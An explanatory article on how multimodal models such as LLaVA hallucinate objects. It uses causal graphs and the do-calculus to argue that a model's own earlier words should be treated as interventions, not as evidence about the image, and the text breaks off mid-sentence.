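# Intervening on Generated Text to Separate Image Evidence from Language Priors in Multimodal Models

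## How a multimodal model writes about an image, and what it means to intervene

A multimodal language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use these models to caption photographs and answer questions about them. A characteristic fault of the models is that they mention things that aren't in the picture. This may be partly because they write one word at a time. Each new word depends on both the image and the words already written, so one wrong word can make another more likely. Some researchers therefore propose treating the model's earlier words as if they had been set from outside and so carried no information about the picture, just as a barometer needle moved to "rain" by hand is no evidence that it will rain. In causal inference, setting a value from outside is an intervention, written do(x).

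### One caption, step by step

LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, is a convenient model to follow because its design is simple. It joins two networks that already existed: the vision encoder of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and Vicuna, a language model. The encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors $Z_v$. A trained matrix $W$ then maps these to vectors $H_v = W Z_v$ of the same size as the vectors that stand for words, so the language model can process them as if they were words. In the later version LLaVA-1.5 a small two-layer network does the job of the matrix, and a picture of 336 × 336 pixels becomes a 24 × 24 grid, or 576 image tokens, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). (A token is the unit a language model works in, usually a word or a piece of one.)

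The language model now has one long sequence in front of it: the image tokens, the user's prompt and whatever it has written so far. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, set out the loop that follows. The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the token it picks is the one that marks the end of the answer. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, write one turn of the loop as

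$$y \sim P(y \mid x, S)$$

where $S$ is the image, $x$ is all the text so far (prompt included) and $y$ is the next token. Then $y$ joins $x$, and the longer $x$ is the input to the next turn. The probability of a whole caption is the product of these single steps.

Information in LLaVA flows only forward along the sequence. The image tokens come first, so nothing the model writes later can change them, and Tan and colleagues stress that the image encoding $H_v$ stays fixed throughout the caption. The hidden states at the text positions, $h$, depend on the image and on every earlier word, and the model computes the scores for the next token from them. A mistaken word therefore doesn't change the image encoding, but it enters every later computation.

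During training, the model learns to predict each word of a reference answer from the image and that answer's earlier words. For LLaVA's instruction data, GPT-4 wrote the reference answers from human captions and object positions. The earlier words in a reference answer are generally a good guide to what is in the picture, but when the model generates an answer itself, the earlier words are its own predictions, which may be wrong.

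### Objects that are not there

Object hallucination means mentioning an object that is not in the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues studied it in older captioning systems in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). They introduced CHAIR, a measure that checks the objects in a caption against human annotations of 80 object types. Its sentence version gives the share of captions with at least one invented object, and its instance version gives the share of all mentioned objects that are invented. On their standard test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained an invented object.

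They suspected two main causes. A system might misread the image, or it might rely on a language prior, which is what it has learned about which words go together regardless of the image. To tell these apart, they trained two helper models, one that predicts objects from the image alone and one that predicts the next word from the earlier words alone. One system captioned a picture "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text-only model ranked "fork" first. Systems that hallucinated more also tended to make errors that the text-only model would have made. This is a good clue that language priors contribute to hallucination, but not proof, because forks do lie beside plates of food and an image encoder can learn that regularity too.

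Tan and colleagues describe a photograph of someone cutting a pizza, which LLaVA captions "A person is cutting a pizza with a knife and fork". They report that neither utensil is in the picture. An object detector, a separate network that lists the things it finds in an image, gave the pizza a score of 0.89 and the person 0.74, but the knife only 0.18 and the fork 0.09. They attribute "fork" to the word "knife", which, once written, shifts the hidden states towards a scene with a fork in it.

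That is plausible, but the caption alone cannot establish it. "Cutting a pizza" comes before both words and might have led the model to write both, and so might the image. Wang and colleagues distinguish over-reliance on text (the prompt and the model's earlier output) from co-occurrence bias, in which a model mentions an absent object because it often appears with one that is present. In their illustration of this bias, a model adds "beer" to a scene with a fork and a spoon, but over-reliance on text can produce the same kind of sentence.

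For theoretical purposes, Tan and colleagues also define object hallucination as a distance between the model's own probability distribution, $p_\theta(y \mid x, S)$, and the ideal one, $p^*(y \mid x, z^*)$, where $z^*$ is the true set of objects in the image. This is broader than the everyday meaning, because a model that preferred "photo" to "picture" more strongly than the ideal model did would show some distance.

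Newer models still rely on the language prior. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models multiple-choice questions, first without an image and then with an image of something rare but real, and looked at the cases where the image contradicted a model's first answer. GPT-5.5 kept its no-image answer in 26% of those cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30%; the smallest open model kept it in 72%. They conclude that scale does not solve the problem, but from their averages it seems fairer to say that scale reduces the problem and leaves much of it in place. In the InternVL3.5 family, the rate falls from 52% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 30% for the 38-billion one.

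Most of these figures concern the influence of the question and of general knowledge, and provide little evidence about the influence of words the model has written itself. One exception is a test in which Ma and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step before answering, which puts more of its own text between the image and the answer. The rate rose from 43% to 48%.

### Seeing and doing

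Tan and colleagues use causal graphs to say precisely what is wrong with letting "knife" count in favour of a fork. A causal graph draws each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow from cause to effect. The graph represents a set of equations, each computing one variable from its direct causes and some chance factors. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that the graph's main assumptions are its missing arrows, because an arrow means only that one variable may directly influence another, while a missing arrow rules that out.

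The example has three variables: temperature $z$, hot drink sales $x$ and ice cream sales $y$. Temperature influences both kinds of sales, and in the first version of the graph neither influences the other. Temperature is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate beyond any effect of one on the other. This correlation arises through the path $x \leftarrow z \rightarrow y$, which is called a back-door path because it starts with an arrow into $x$.

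Some paths don't carry correlation. Suppose that hot drinks and ice cream both add to a café's takings. Takings are then a collider on the path between them, a variable that two arrows point into. A collider blocks correlation along the path unless we condition on it, which means taking its value as known. If takings were high on a day when few hot drinks sold, the ice cream must have sold well, even if we already know the weather. Pearl makes the same point with two independent coins, which become dependent once someone reports that at least one of them shows tails.

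The general test for reading independence off a graph is called d-separation. A set of known variables blocks a path if

- the path runs through a member of the set that is not a collider on that path, or
- the path contains a collider such that neither it nor anything it influences, directly or indirectly, belongs to the set.

If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent once the set is known. In the first café graph, knowing the temperature makes hot drinks and ice cream independent. Knowing the takings as well makes them dependent again.

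The do-operator represents an intervention. In Pearl's definition, $\text{do}(x)$ deletes the equation that normally determines $x$, sets $x$ to a constant, and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes all arrows into $x$. The quantity $P(y \mid \text{do}(x))$ is the probability of $y$ in the altered system, while $P(y \mid x)$ is its probability in the original system among the cases where $x$ happened to take that value.

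Some invented numbers show the difference. Half of all days are cold. The café sells many hot drinks on 80% of cold days and 20% of warm days, and many ice creams on 10% of cold days and 70% of warm days, so ice cream does well on 40% of days overall. Among days with many hot drinks, 80% are cold, and ice cream does well on only 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 22% of them. Now let the owner force hot drinks up every day by handing one to each customer. The weather does not respond, half the days are still cold, and ice cream does well on 40% of days, as before. In symbols:

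$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

$$P(y \mid \text{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Only the last factor differs. Conditioning, which means updating on $x$ as something observed, revises the estimate of the temperature, and intervening leaves that estimate where it was. (The second formula holds here because $z$ blocks the only back-door path. For graphs in general, the three rules of the do-calculus, which Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, restates, settle whether an interventional probability has such a translation at all.)

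In the second version of the graph, hot drink sales also have a real effect on ice cream sales, because some customers want something cold after something hot. Suppose that selling many hot drinks raises the chance of good ice cream sales by ten percentage points in any weather.

| Chance that ice cream sells well | Many hot drinks | Few hot drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-drink sales observed, $P(y \mid x)$ | 32% | 58% |
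| Hot-drink sales set, $P(y \mid \text{do}(x))$ | 50% | 40% |

In the observed figures, hot drinks appear to hurt ice cream sales, but they actually help. Tan and colleagues write that $P(y \mid x)$ "overestimates" the causal effect in this graph, but in their own example it underestimates the effect, because cold weather pushes the two kinds of sales in opposite directions. The word fits captions better. For example, a laid table is a confounder that makes both "knife" and "fork" more likely, which inflates the association between the two words.

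If the owner knows the temperature from a thermometer, observing hot-drink sales and setting them lead to the same prediction for ice cream, because the sales add no information about the weather. Much of the argument over multimodal models is about whether the image plays the same role as the thermometer.

### The question about "knife"

Tan and colleagues apply the second café graph to captions. The text so far replaces hot drinks, the next token replaces ice cream, and the object variable $z$, which represents the objects that are in the image or are believed to be, replaces the temperature. (They use $z$ variously for the model's hidden states, an estimate that depends on the image alone, and the output of a detector.) The question is whether the word "knife", once the model has written it, should raise the model's estimate that a fork is in the image. If the model conditions on its text,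 "knife" is a sign of a laid table and the estimate goes up. If it treats the text as an intervention, "knife" can still affect grammar and phrasing, and can make "fork" the idiomatic next word, but it doesn't change the estimate of what is in the image.

Tan and colleagues say that it should not, and their decoder, Causal Object-Aware Decoding (COAD), tries to implement this with an object detector and two versions of LLaVA. Other methods leave the text unchanged and intervene on the image side. *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) amplifies the network's attention to image tokens, and Wang and colleagues strengthen the influence of image tokens until it matches that of the text. Neither method requires deciding whether "knife" is evidence, provided that the image has enough influence relative to that word.

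Researchers can also measure how earlier text actually affects a model's answers by planting a false object in that text, running the model and comparing the answers. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) did this with simulated conversations and found that hallucinations in earlier turns led models to hallucinate further. *MM-Snowball* (2026) plants the false object in the third turn by asking, for example, why a non-existent thing is running. It then refers to the object only as "it" or "they" to test whether the model keeps building on the false premise.

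## The view that a model's own words are actions, not evidence

Someone who reads "knife" in another person's caption is right to think the picture is more likely to contain a fork, because the writer saw the picture. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that a model should not draw this kind of conclusion from its own words. They wrote about models that imitate an expert, such as a driver, by predicting the expert's next action. Their examples don't involve images, but the argument applies fairly directly to captions.

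### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize, 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows $\theta$ opens box $a$, which always contains the prize. A model learns from records of many such rounds. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not that the expert already knew where the prize was.

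The model predicts the expert as well as possible. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and the prize is there.

Now the model has to choose a box itself, and it does so by sampling from its own prediction of what the expert would do. That amounts to tossing a coin. If it then conditions on its choice as it did on the expert's, $P(\theta \mid a)$ is 1 for $\theta = a$, and

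$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1$$

This holds for either box. The model predicts a prize whichever one it opens, and half the time it finds a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If the choice counts as an intervention instead, the arrow from $\theta$ to $a$ disappears, the estimate of $\theta$ stays at 1/2, and

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

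which is correct. More records of the same kind would not cure the delusion, because in every one of them the person opening the box knew where the prize was.

Once the box is open and its contents $o$ are visible, the two ways of updating the estimate of $\theta$ differ by a single factor:

| Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|
| $P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$ | $P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$ |

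The intervention drops $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would have chosen box $a$ if the prize were in box $\theta$. The action still appears in $P(o \mid \theta, a)$, because what the model finds depends on which box it opens. So a model that intervenes learns from the results of its actions, but not from the actions themselves. Suppose it opens box 1 and finds the frog. The formula on the right then puts the prize in box 2. The formula on the left gives zero for both boxes, because no expert ever opened a box with a frog in it.

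### How a model gets stuck

The delusion gets worse over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert is imperfect this time, pulling the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Each win on a machine multiplies the odds that it, rather than some other given machine, is the best by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each loss divides those odds by 3. A model that conditions on its own pull also multiplies them by 0.6/0.1 = 6, because the expert would usually pull the best machine. For this model, even a losing pull doubles the odds, so if it happens to start on a bad machine, it can become more and more confident in that machine while losing most of the time.

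Ortega and colleagues print three runs of twenty pulls for each version. The conditioning version settled on the best machine once and on a bad one twice, while the intervening version found the best machine in all three. (These runs are better as illustrations than as data. With the stated settings no machine should ever have more than a 60% chance of being pulled next, yet in one run the model pulls the same machine 19 times out of 20.)

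Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a more systematic test in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They varied how often the expert errs and how noisy the feedback is, and ran each setting for 2,000 steps. The intervening learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The conditioning learner matched the expert in some settings, but a slight change in either quantity could make it repeat its first random choice indefinitely. They call this latching, and note that engineers had already seen it in steering and braking systems trained on human driving.

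Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, expect the delusion to be large when the expert's choices reveal more about the hidden variable than the environment does, and small when the environment reveals more. In their example, human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down for ice that nobody can see. A self-driving car trained on their behaviour could then infer from its own high speed that there is no ice.

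### The rule for words

From the box example, Ortega and colleagues derive the general rule of conditioning on what comes from outside the model and intervening on what the model produced. In a conversation, this means treating the user's words as observations and the model's words as actions. The hidden variable is whatever the people who wrote the training text knew that is not available to the model, such as their intentions.

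They work through a sequence in which the user writes $x_1$, the model writes $x_2$ and the user writes $x_3$. When the model predicts the fourth word, its estimate of $\theta$ should be

$$P(\theta \mid x_1, \text{do}(x_2), x_3) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2)$$

The factor $P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)$ drops out, but $x_2$ remains as context for the user's reply. If a fast-food chatbot says the menu is cheeseburgers and the customer answers "no, it's tacos", that answer is evidence about the menu, but it makes sense only given what the chatbot wrote.

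Captions are a simpler case, because nobody replies between words. Only the image and the prompt come from outside the model, so under this rule only they should affect the estimate of what is in the picture. Causal Object-Aware Decoding departs from the rule in one detail, because Tan and colleagues include the prompt in the text $x$ on which they intervene, whereas Ortega and colleagues would condition on it. A user who asks what colour the dog is, for example, gives some evidence that the picture contains a dog.

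Ortega and colleagues state two limits on the argument. One is that we can't determine the result of an intervention without knowing the causal structure. Suppose a host waits until a box is chosen and then puts the prize in it. The arrow now runs from $a$ to $\theta$, so $\text{do}(a)$ does not cut it, and the model is justified in being certain where the prize is. The expert's records would look the same in both games, so the model could not learn from any number of them which game it is playing.

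Conditioning and intervening agree in the other limit, where $\theta$ is visible, as it is to the café owner with a thermometer. Ortega and colleagues extend this to observations detailed enough to contain $\theta$ implicitly, as a photograph might.

### Training a model to intervene

A standard language model has no setting for $\text{do}(x)$. Ortega and colleagues propose training the model to distinguish actions from evidence by using a different error signal for each.

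For each practice task, the trainer draws a value of $\theta$ and shows it to an expert but not to the model. To act, the model gives a probability to each possible action and samples one, which goes into the history. The expert then reveals which action they would have taken at that point. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's action, and the trainer discards the expert's action after computing it. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the error signal is about an action that nobody took. The model learns to predict observations by factual teaching, in which it predicts what the environment will return and the loss depends on what the environment actually returns.

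This works because of who produced the history. The model never sees $\theta$, so its own actions in these practice rounds say nothing about $\theta$ beyond what earlier observations had already told it. Ordinary conditional probabilities fitted to such histories are therefore equal to interventional ones:

$$P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, o_{<t}) = Q(a_t \mid \text{do}(a_{<t}), o_{<t})$$

where $P$ is the trained model and $Q$ the true process with the expert in it. With the boxes, the model opens one at random, finds a frog half the time and learns to predict a prize with probability 1/2. It needs no causal machinery when it is in use.

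The method gives the model much more to learn. Ortega and colleagues advise treating $x$ and $\text{do}(x)$ as different symbols, so a history of three binary symbols has 64 possible versions instead of 8. In a chat, either party might produce any given word, so the model has to learn every word both as its own action and as an observation. The method also requires an expert. For captions, the model would write half a caption, mistakes included, and someone who can see the picture would show how to continue it.

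Recordings cannot, in general, replace the expert. Once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and another recording that contains the action may come from a task with a different $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Vuorio and colleagues prove that it is possible, but their proof assumes infinitely many recordings of infinite length and a hidden variable that stays fixed throughout each one. Their practical algorithm lets the learner explore the environment. Swamy and colleagues also find that a learner can succeed without querying an expert if it acts in the environment during training. The hidden variable may well change during a conversation, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends this work to hidden variables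 that change over time and that the expert only partly knows.

### Do language models delude themselves?

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, apply the argument to made-up facts. A model that has no information about who wrote a research paper might generate the name "Maxwell". Its next input then contains a sentence naming Maxwell as the author, and people who wrote such sentences in the training data generally knew who the author was. So the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. They argue that a larger model trained on more text of the same kind would do the same, but that further training on the model's own output can solve the problem without an expert.

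They tested this with a very small network and a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and the other five varied. The experts in the training games always knew the whole code, so the network learned that the lock opens once someone has set the last switches. After further training on its own games, with failures marked, the gap between its predictions of success and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate only rose from 16.3% to 17.1%. As the theory predicts, the network became less overconfident but still didn't know the whole code.

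Douglas and colleagues point out that standard methods for turning a language model into an assistant, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also train the model on its own output. If they are right, current chat models should be less prone to self-delusion than a model trained only to imitate reference answers, as LLaVA was. Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to future work.

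Observations of chat models are consistent with the argument but don't really test it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to look for GPT-5.2 replies that went wrong because they followed the model's earlier replies too closely. The judge flagged 104 of 729 replies. In 39 of these the model stuck to an earlier task or storyline after the user had changed it, in 30 it carried over unsuitable code, and in 27 it repeated a false fact. They then replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the 96 replies in these three groups. The judge found no such fault in the new replies.

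That rules out length as the explanation. But random encyclopedia passages contain no false fact about the conversation to repeat, so the result was close to guaranteed. It cannot show whether GPT-5.2 had treated its earlier statements as evidence or had only copied them. Replacing text is also cruder than the intervention Ortega and colleagues recommend. One user in the data had asked for references and then wrote that "the second one" wasn't working. The model needs that list in its context to answer. Their intervention would keep the list and drop only the inference that the references must be good because they are in it. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that removing all earlier replies raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, in a selected set of conversations that had gone badly, neutralizing one particular reply improved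 the outcome in 63.7% of cases.

### When one's own action is evidence

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, defend the opposite policy, in which an agent updates its beliefs about the world on its own actions as well as on what it observes. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A copy that treats its choice as an intervention will defect, while one that treats its choice as evidence about its twin will cooperate, and so will the twin. They also give the practical reason that today's large models estimate conditional probabilities and "do not easily allow for causal intervention".

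The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the twins' choices have a common cause, their shared program, while the position of the prize in the game with the boxes has no influence on the coin toss. A model with an accurate description of itself, including the fact that it doesn't know $\theta$, could condition on its own choice and still get $P(\theta \mid a) = 1/2$. The delusion arises only when the model treats its own action as the expert's, and counterfactual teaching removes it by supplying histories containing actions the expert did not take. Unlike the coin toss, the word "knife" in a caption carries some information about what is in the picture, because the model wrote it after processing the picture. This makes the case for intervening on captions somewhat weaker.

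### An earlier attempt with images

Qi, Niu and colleagues applied the do-operator to image-and-text systems before Ortega and colleagues wrote. Their 2019 paper, *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog*, used it in the systems that won that year's Visual Dialog Challenge. In this task a system receives a photograph $I$, a history $H$ (a caption plus the earlier questions and answers) and a new question $Q$, and ranks 100 candidate answers. The main measure, NDCG, is highest when the system ranks the answers from most to least relevant, as judged by human raters.

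Their first principle is to delete the direct link from the history to the answer $A$. The history should help the system work out what "it" refers to in the question, and the answer should come from the question and the picture. Systems with the direct link tended to give answers about as long as the earlier ones and to copy irrelevant words from them, such as "sink". Deleting the link raised NDCG by 3 to 5 points in the four systems they tried.

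The second principle adds a confounder that nobody observed, the user's preference $U$. People who have just read "he" several times may prefer "Yes, he is" to a plain "Yes", and the same preference affects the questions they ask. Qi and colleagues remove its influence with

$$P(A \mid \text{do}(Q, H, I)) = \sum_u P(A \mid Q, H, I, u)\,P(u \mid H)$$

Conditioning would have used the weight $P(u \mid Q, H, I)$. Intervening on the question removes it from the weight by cutting the arrow from the preference to the question. The image drops out because nothing in Qi and colleagues' graph connects it to the preference. The history stays, even though the intervention covers it too, because an intervention cuts only the arrows into a variable, and their arrow runs from the history to the preference. Setting the history therefore still changes what the user prefers, just as the choice of box still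 fixes the position of the prize when the host waits for that choice.

So whether intervening on earlier text discards what that text suggests about the hidden variable depends on the direction of the arrow between them, which can be hard to settle. Elsewhere in the same work, Qi and colleagues say that a user's taste, such as a preference for long answers, stays the same through all ten rounds of a dialogue. A taste present from the start would have shaped the history, which puts an arrow from $U$ to $H$. The intervention would cut that arrow, and the weight would be the unconditional $P(u)$. The same choice arises with captions. If $z$ is the set of objects in the scene, it comes before the words, and $\text{do}(x)$ cuts the link. If $z$ is the hidden states at the text positions, the words come before it, and the link remains.

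Since nobody had recorded $U$, Qi and colleagues approximated the weight $P(u \mid H)$ in three ways. The simplest uses how often each answer follows each of 55 question types, such as "what color". The second uses the relevance scores that human raters gave to candidate answers in part of the training data. For the third, they used the same scores to train a table of 100 vectors, which the system weights according to the history. The results below are for LF, the simplest of the four systems. MRR, an older measure, is higher when a system ranks the person's actual answer closer to the top.

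| Version of LF | Trained on human relevance scores | NDCG (%) | MRR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 57.21 | 64.33 |
| Direct history link deleted | No | 61.88 | 61.46 |
| Adjusted by question type | No | 58.97 | 64.42 |
| Plain regression on the scores | Yes | 67.82 | 51.82 |
| Adjusted with the scores, best loss function | Yes | 72.36 | 50.38 |
| Adjusted with the learned table | Yes | 72.65 | 50.18 |
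| Learned table, history link deleted | Yes | 73.63 | 50.56 |

With both principles applied, the four systems gained between 15.0 and 16.4 points of NDCG. Most of that gain appears only when the relevance scores are used in training, and NDCG measures agreement with the same kind of scores. Plain regression on the scores, which Qi and colleagues present as a poor approximation to their formula, already improves LF by 10.6 points. Their own loss functions add at most 4.5 more, and they say the best of these works well because it suits a ranking task, which would help with or without a confounder.

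MRR collapses at the same point in the table. Qi and colleagues reply that this measure unfairly penalises a system for ranking "yes" as highly as "yes, he is". That is a reasonable defence of the rankings, but it doesn't connect them with the causal adjustment, because adjusting by question type left MRR unchanged. The question-type version is the only one that adjusts for preference without the relevance scores. It gained 1.8 points, but Qi and colleagues concede that it undermines the adjustment, because it takes the weight from the question, which the intervention was supposed to exclude. The better-supported result is that hiding the dialogue history from the part of the system that chooses the answer improved all four systems without new labels, though MRR fell somewhat.

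## The rules that turn a question about intervention into one about observed probabilities

The café owner can find out how more hot-drink sales affect ice cream sales by giving hot drinks away. Someone with only the sales records can't do that, and the records come from a café where nobody intervened. But sometimes the records and the causal graph together determine $P(y \mid \text{do}(x))$, which is then called identifiable. Identifying it means rewriting it in terms of ordinary conditional probabilities. Pearl (1995) set out three rules for doing this, known as the do-calculus, in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. Tan and colleagues use two of them to work out how likely each next word is if the earlier words don't count as evidence about the image.

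### The three rules

Each rule permits one change to a probability if d-separation holds in a copy of the graph with certain arrows removed. Let $y$ be the outcome, $a$ anything already set by intervention, $b$ the variable the rule is about, and $c$ anything else we have observed. (Pearl writes $x$, $z$ and $w$ for $a$, $b$ and $c$, but $x$ and $z$ have other meanings in the caption problem.) A bar over a variable, as in $G_{\overline{A}}$, means that the arrows into it are removed from the graph, and a bar under it, as in $G_{\underline{B}}$, means that the arrows out of it are removed.

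Rule 1 lets us drop an observation:

$$P(y \mid \text{do}(a), b, c) = P(y \mid \text{do}(a), c) \quad \text{if } (Y \perp B \mid A, C) \text{ in } G_{\overline{A}}$$

The condition in brackets means that $A$ and $C$ together block every path between $Y$ and $B$. This is ordinary d-separation, checked in the graph that remains after the intervention. Suppose that football matches bring in people who buy only hot drinks. If hot drinks sell well one day, learning that there was a match makes cold weather less likely, because the match could explain the sales, and so makes good ice cream sales more likely. But if the owner has set the hot-drink sales, we learn nothing about the weather from the match and can ignore it. This is because hot-drink sales are a collider between the match and the temperature, and the intervention removes both arrows into them.

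Rule 2 lets us treat an action as an observation:

$$P(y \mid \text{do}(a), \text{do}(b), c) = P(y \mid \text{do}(a), b, c) \quad \text{if } (Y \perp B \mid A, C) \text{ in } G_{\overline{A}\,\underline{B}}$$

Once the arrows out of $B$ are removed, only back-door paths connect $B$ and $Y$, and the rule applies if $A$ and $C$ block all of them. This is why the café owner with a thermometer makes the same prediction from hot-drink sales whether the sales were observed or set.

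Rule 3 lets us drop an action:

$$P(y \mid \text{do}(a), \text{do}(b), c) = P(y \mid \text{do}(a), c) \quad \text{if } (Y \perp B \mid A, C) \text{ in } G_{\overline{A}\,\overline{B(C)}}$$

Giving away hot drinks doesn't change the weather, so the probability of a cold day stays the same. In the graph, once we remove the arrow into hot-drink sales, the only path from them to the temperature runs through ice cream sales, which are a collider.

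$B(C)$ means the members of $B$ that do not influence anything in $C$, directly or indirectly, in $G_{\overline{A}}$. The rule removes the arrows into those members only. The first café graph, in which hot drinks have no effect on ice cream, shows why if we also count the paper cups in the bin. If customers chose their own drinks, a full bin suggests cold weather and poor ice cream sales. If the owner decided how many hot drinks to hand out, the bin reflects only that decision. Deleting the action would therefore change the prediction, so the rule doesn't allow the deletion.

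### Whether three rules are enough

In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the rules could derive every identifiable effect. In 2006 two pairs of researchers independently proved that the rules can. Huang and Valtorta, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, took an algorithm that finds every identifiable effect of the form $P(y \mid \text{do}(x))$ and showed that its steps follow from the rules. They also found that Rule 1 is redundant, because wherever it applies, Rule 2 can turn the observation into an action and Rule 3 can then delete the action.

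*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, by Shpitser and Pearl, extends the result to effects conditional on other observations. Captions require this version because the model is given the image. It needs a separate proof because an extra observation can help identify the effect by blocking a path, or hinder identification by opening one at a collider.

The rules are complete, so if no sequence of them removes every $\text{do}$, at least two causal models fit the same graph and the same observed probabilities but give different values for the effect.

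In an invented example, half of all captions contain "knife", and "fork" follows in 90% of those and in 10% of the rest. Both words may depend on whether the table was laid, which nobody recorded. Two causal models fit these captions. In both, people write "knife" exactly when the table is laid. In the first, "fork" then depends only on the table, and in the second it depends only on the word "knife". Collecting more captions would not show which model is right. But if someone wrote "knife" into every caption, "fork" would follow in 50% of them under the first model and 90% under the second.

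### The graph behind a caption

Tan and colleagues begin with a graph that has a separate copy of the text for each step. At every step, the text so far, the image $S$ and the object variable $z$ all influence the next token, which then joins the text. The image and $z$, which stay the same throughout, have therefore influenced every word that the model has written so far, and when Tan and colleagues compress the steps into one, this history becomes an arrow from each of them to $x$. The compressed graph has six arrows:

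- from the image: $S \rightarrow z$, $S \rightarrow x$ and $S \rightarrow y$
- from the object variable: $z \rightarrow x$ and $z \rightarrow y$
- from the text so far: $x \rightarrow y$.

The arrow $S \rightarrow z$ describes how a model forms a belief about the objects from the image. If $z$ meant the objects themselves, the arrow should arguably point the other way, since the objects cause the photograph. The derivation below works with either direction. It also works when the outcome is the token that an ideal model would write, as in Tan and colleagues' version, as long as the same arrows lead into that token.

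### The derivation, line by line

The aim is to get rid of $\text{do}(x)$ in the probability of the next token:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(y \mid S, \text{do}(x)) &= \sum_z P(y \mid S, \text{do}(x), z)\,P(z \mid S, \text{do}(x)) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid S, \text{do}(x), z)\,P(z \mid S) && \text{(Rule 3)} \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid S, x, z)\,P(z \mid S) && \text{(Rule 2)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line needs no causal assumptions. It splits the probability into cases, one for each possible set of objects, and weights each case by its probability in the system after the intervention.

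In the second line, Rule 3 removes $\text{do}(x)$ from the weight. Here the outcome is $z$, the action is $x$ and the other observation is $S$. The text does not influence the image, so the exception about influencing an observed variable doesn't apply, and we remove both arrows into $x$. The only arrow left at $x$ goes to $y$, so every path from $x$ to $z$ passes through $y$, where it meets an arrow pointing the other way. Since the model has not yet written the next token, $y$ is an unobserved collider and blocks all these paths. In the original graph, the arrow $z \rightarrow x$ connects the two directly, which is why a word can count as evidence about the objects.

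The third line uses Rule 2 to turn $\text{do}(x)`$ into plain $x$ in the other factor. This time the outcome is $y$, we condition on $S$ and $z$, and we remove the arrow out of $x$. Four back-door paths remain, and each is blocked because $S$ or $z$ lies on it as a non-collider.

| Rule | Path | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 3 | $x \rightarrow y \leftarrow z$ | the unobserved collider $y$ |
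| Rule 3 | $x \rightarrow y \leftarrow S \rightarrow z$ | $y$, and also $S$, which is known |
| Rule 2 | $x \leftarrow z \rightarrow y$ | $z$ |
| Rule 2 | $x \leftarrow S \rightarrow y$ | $S$ |
| Rule 2 | $x \leftarrow S \rightarrow z \rightarrow y$ | $S$ and $z$ |
| Rule 2 | $x \leftarrow z \leftarrow S \rightarrow y$ | $z$ and $S$ |

Pearl used the same three steps in 1995 for a graph in which smoking leads to tar in the lungs, tar leads to cancer, and an unobserved genotype influences both smoking and cancer. He found the effect of tar on cancer by summing over whether people smoke. Rule 3 applies because tar doesn't cause smoking, and Rule 2 applies because smoking lies on the only back-door path, which runs through the genotype.

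### Back-door adjustment within one image

The result is a version of back-door adjustment, the standard way of correcting for confounders. A set of variables $Z$ meets the back-door criterion for the effect of $x$ on $y$ if

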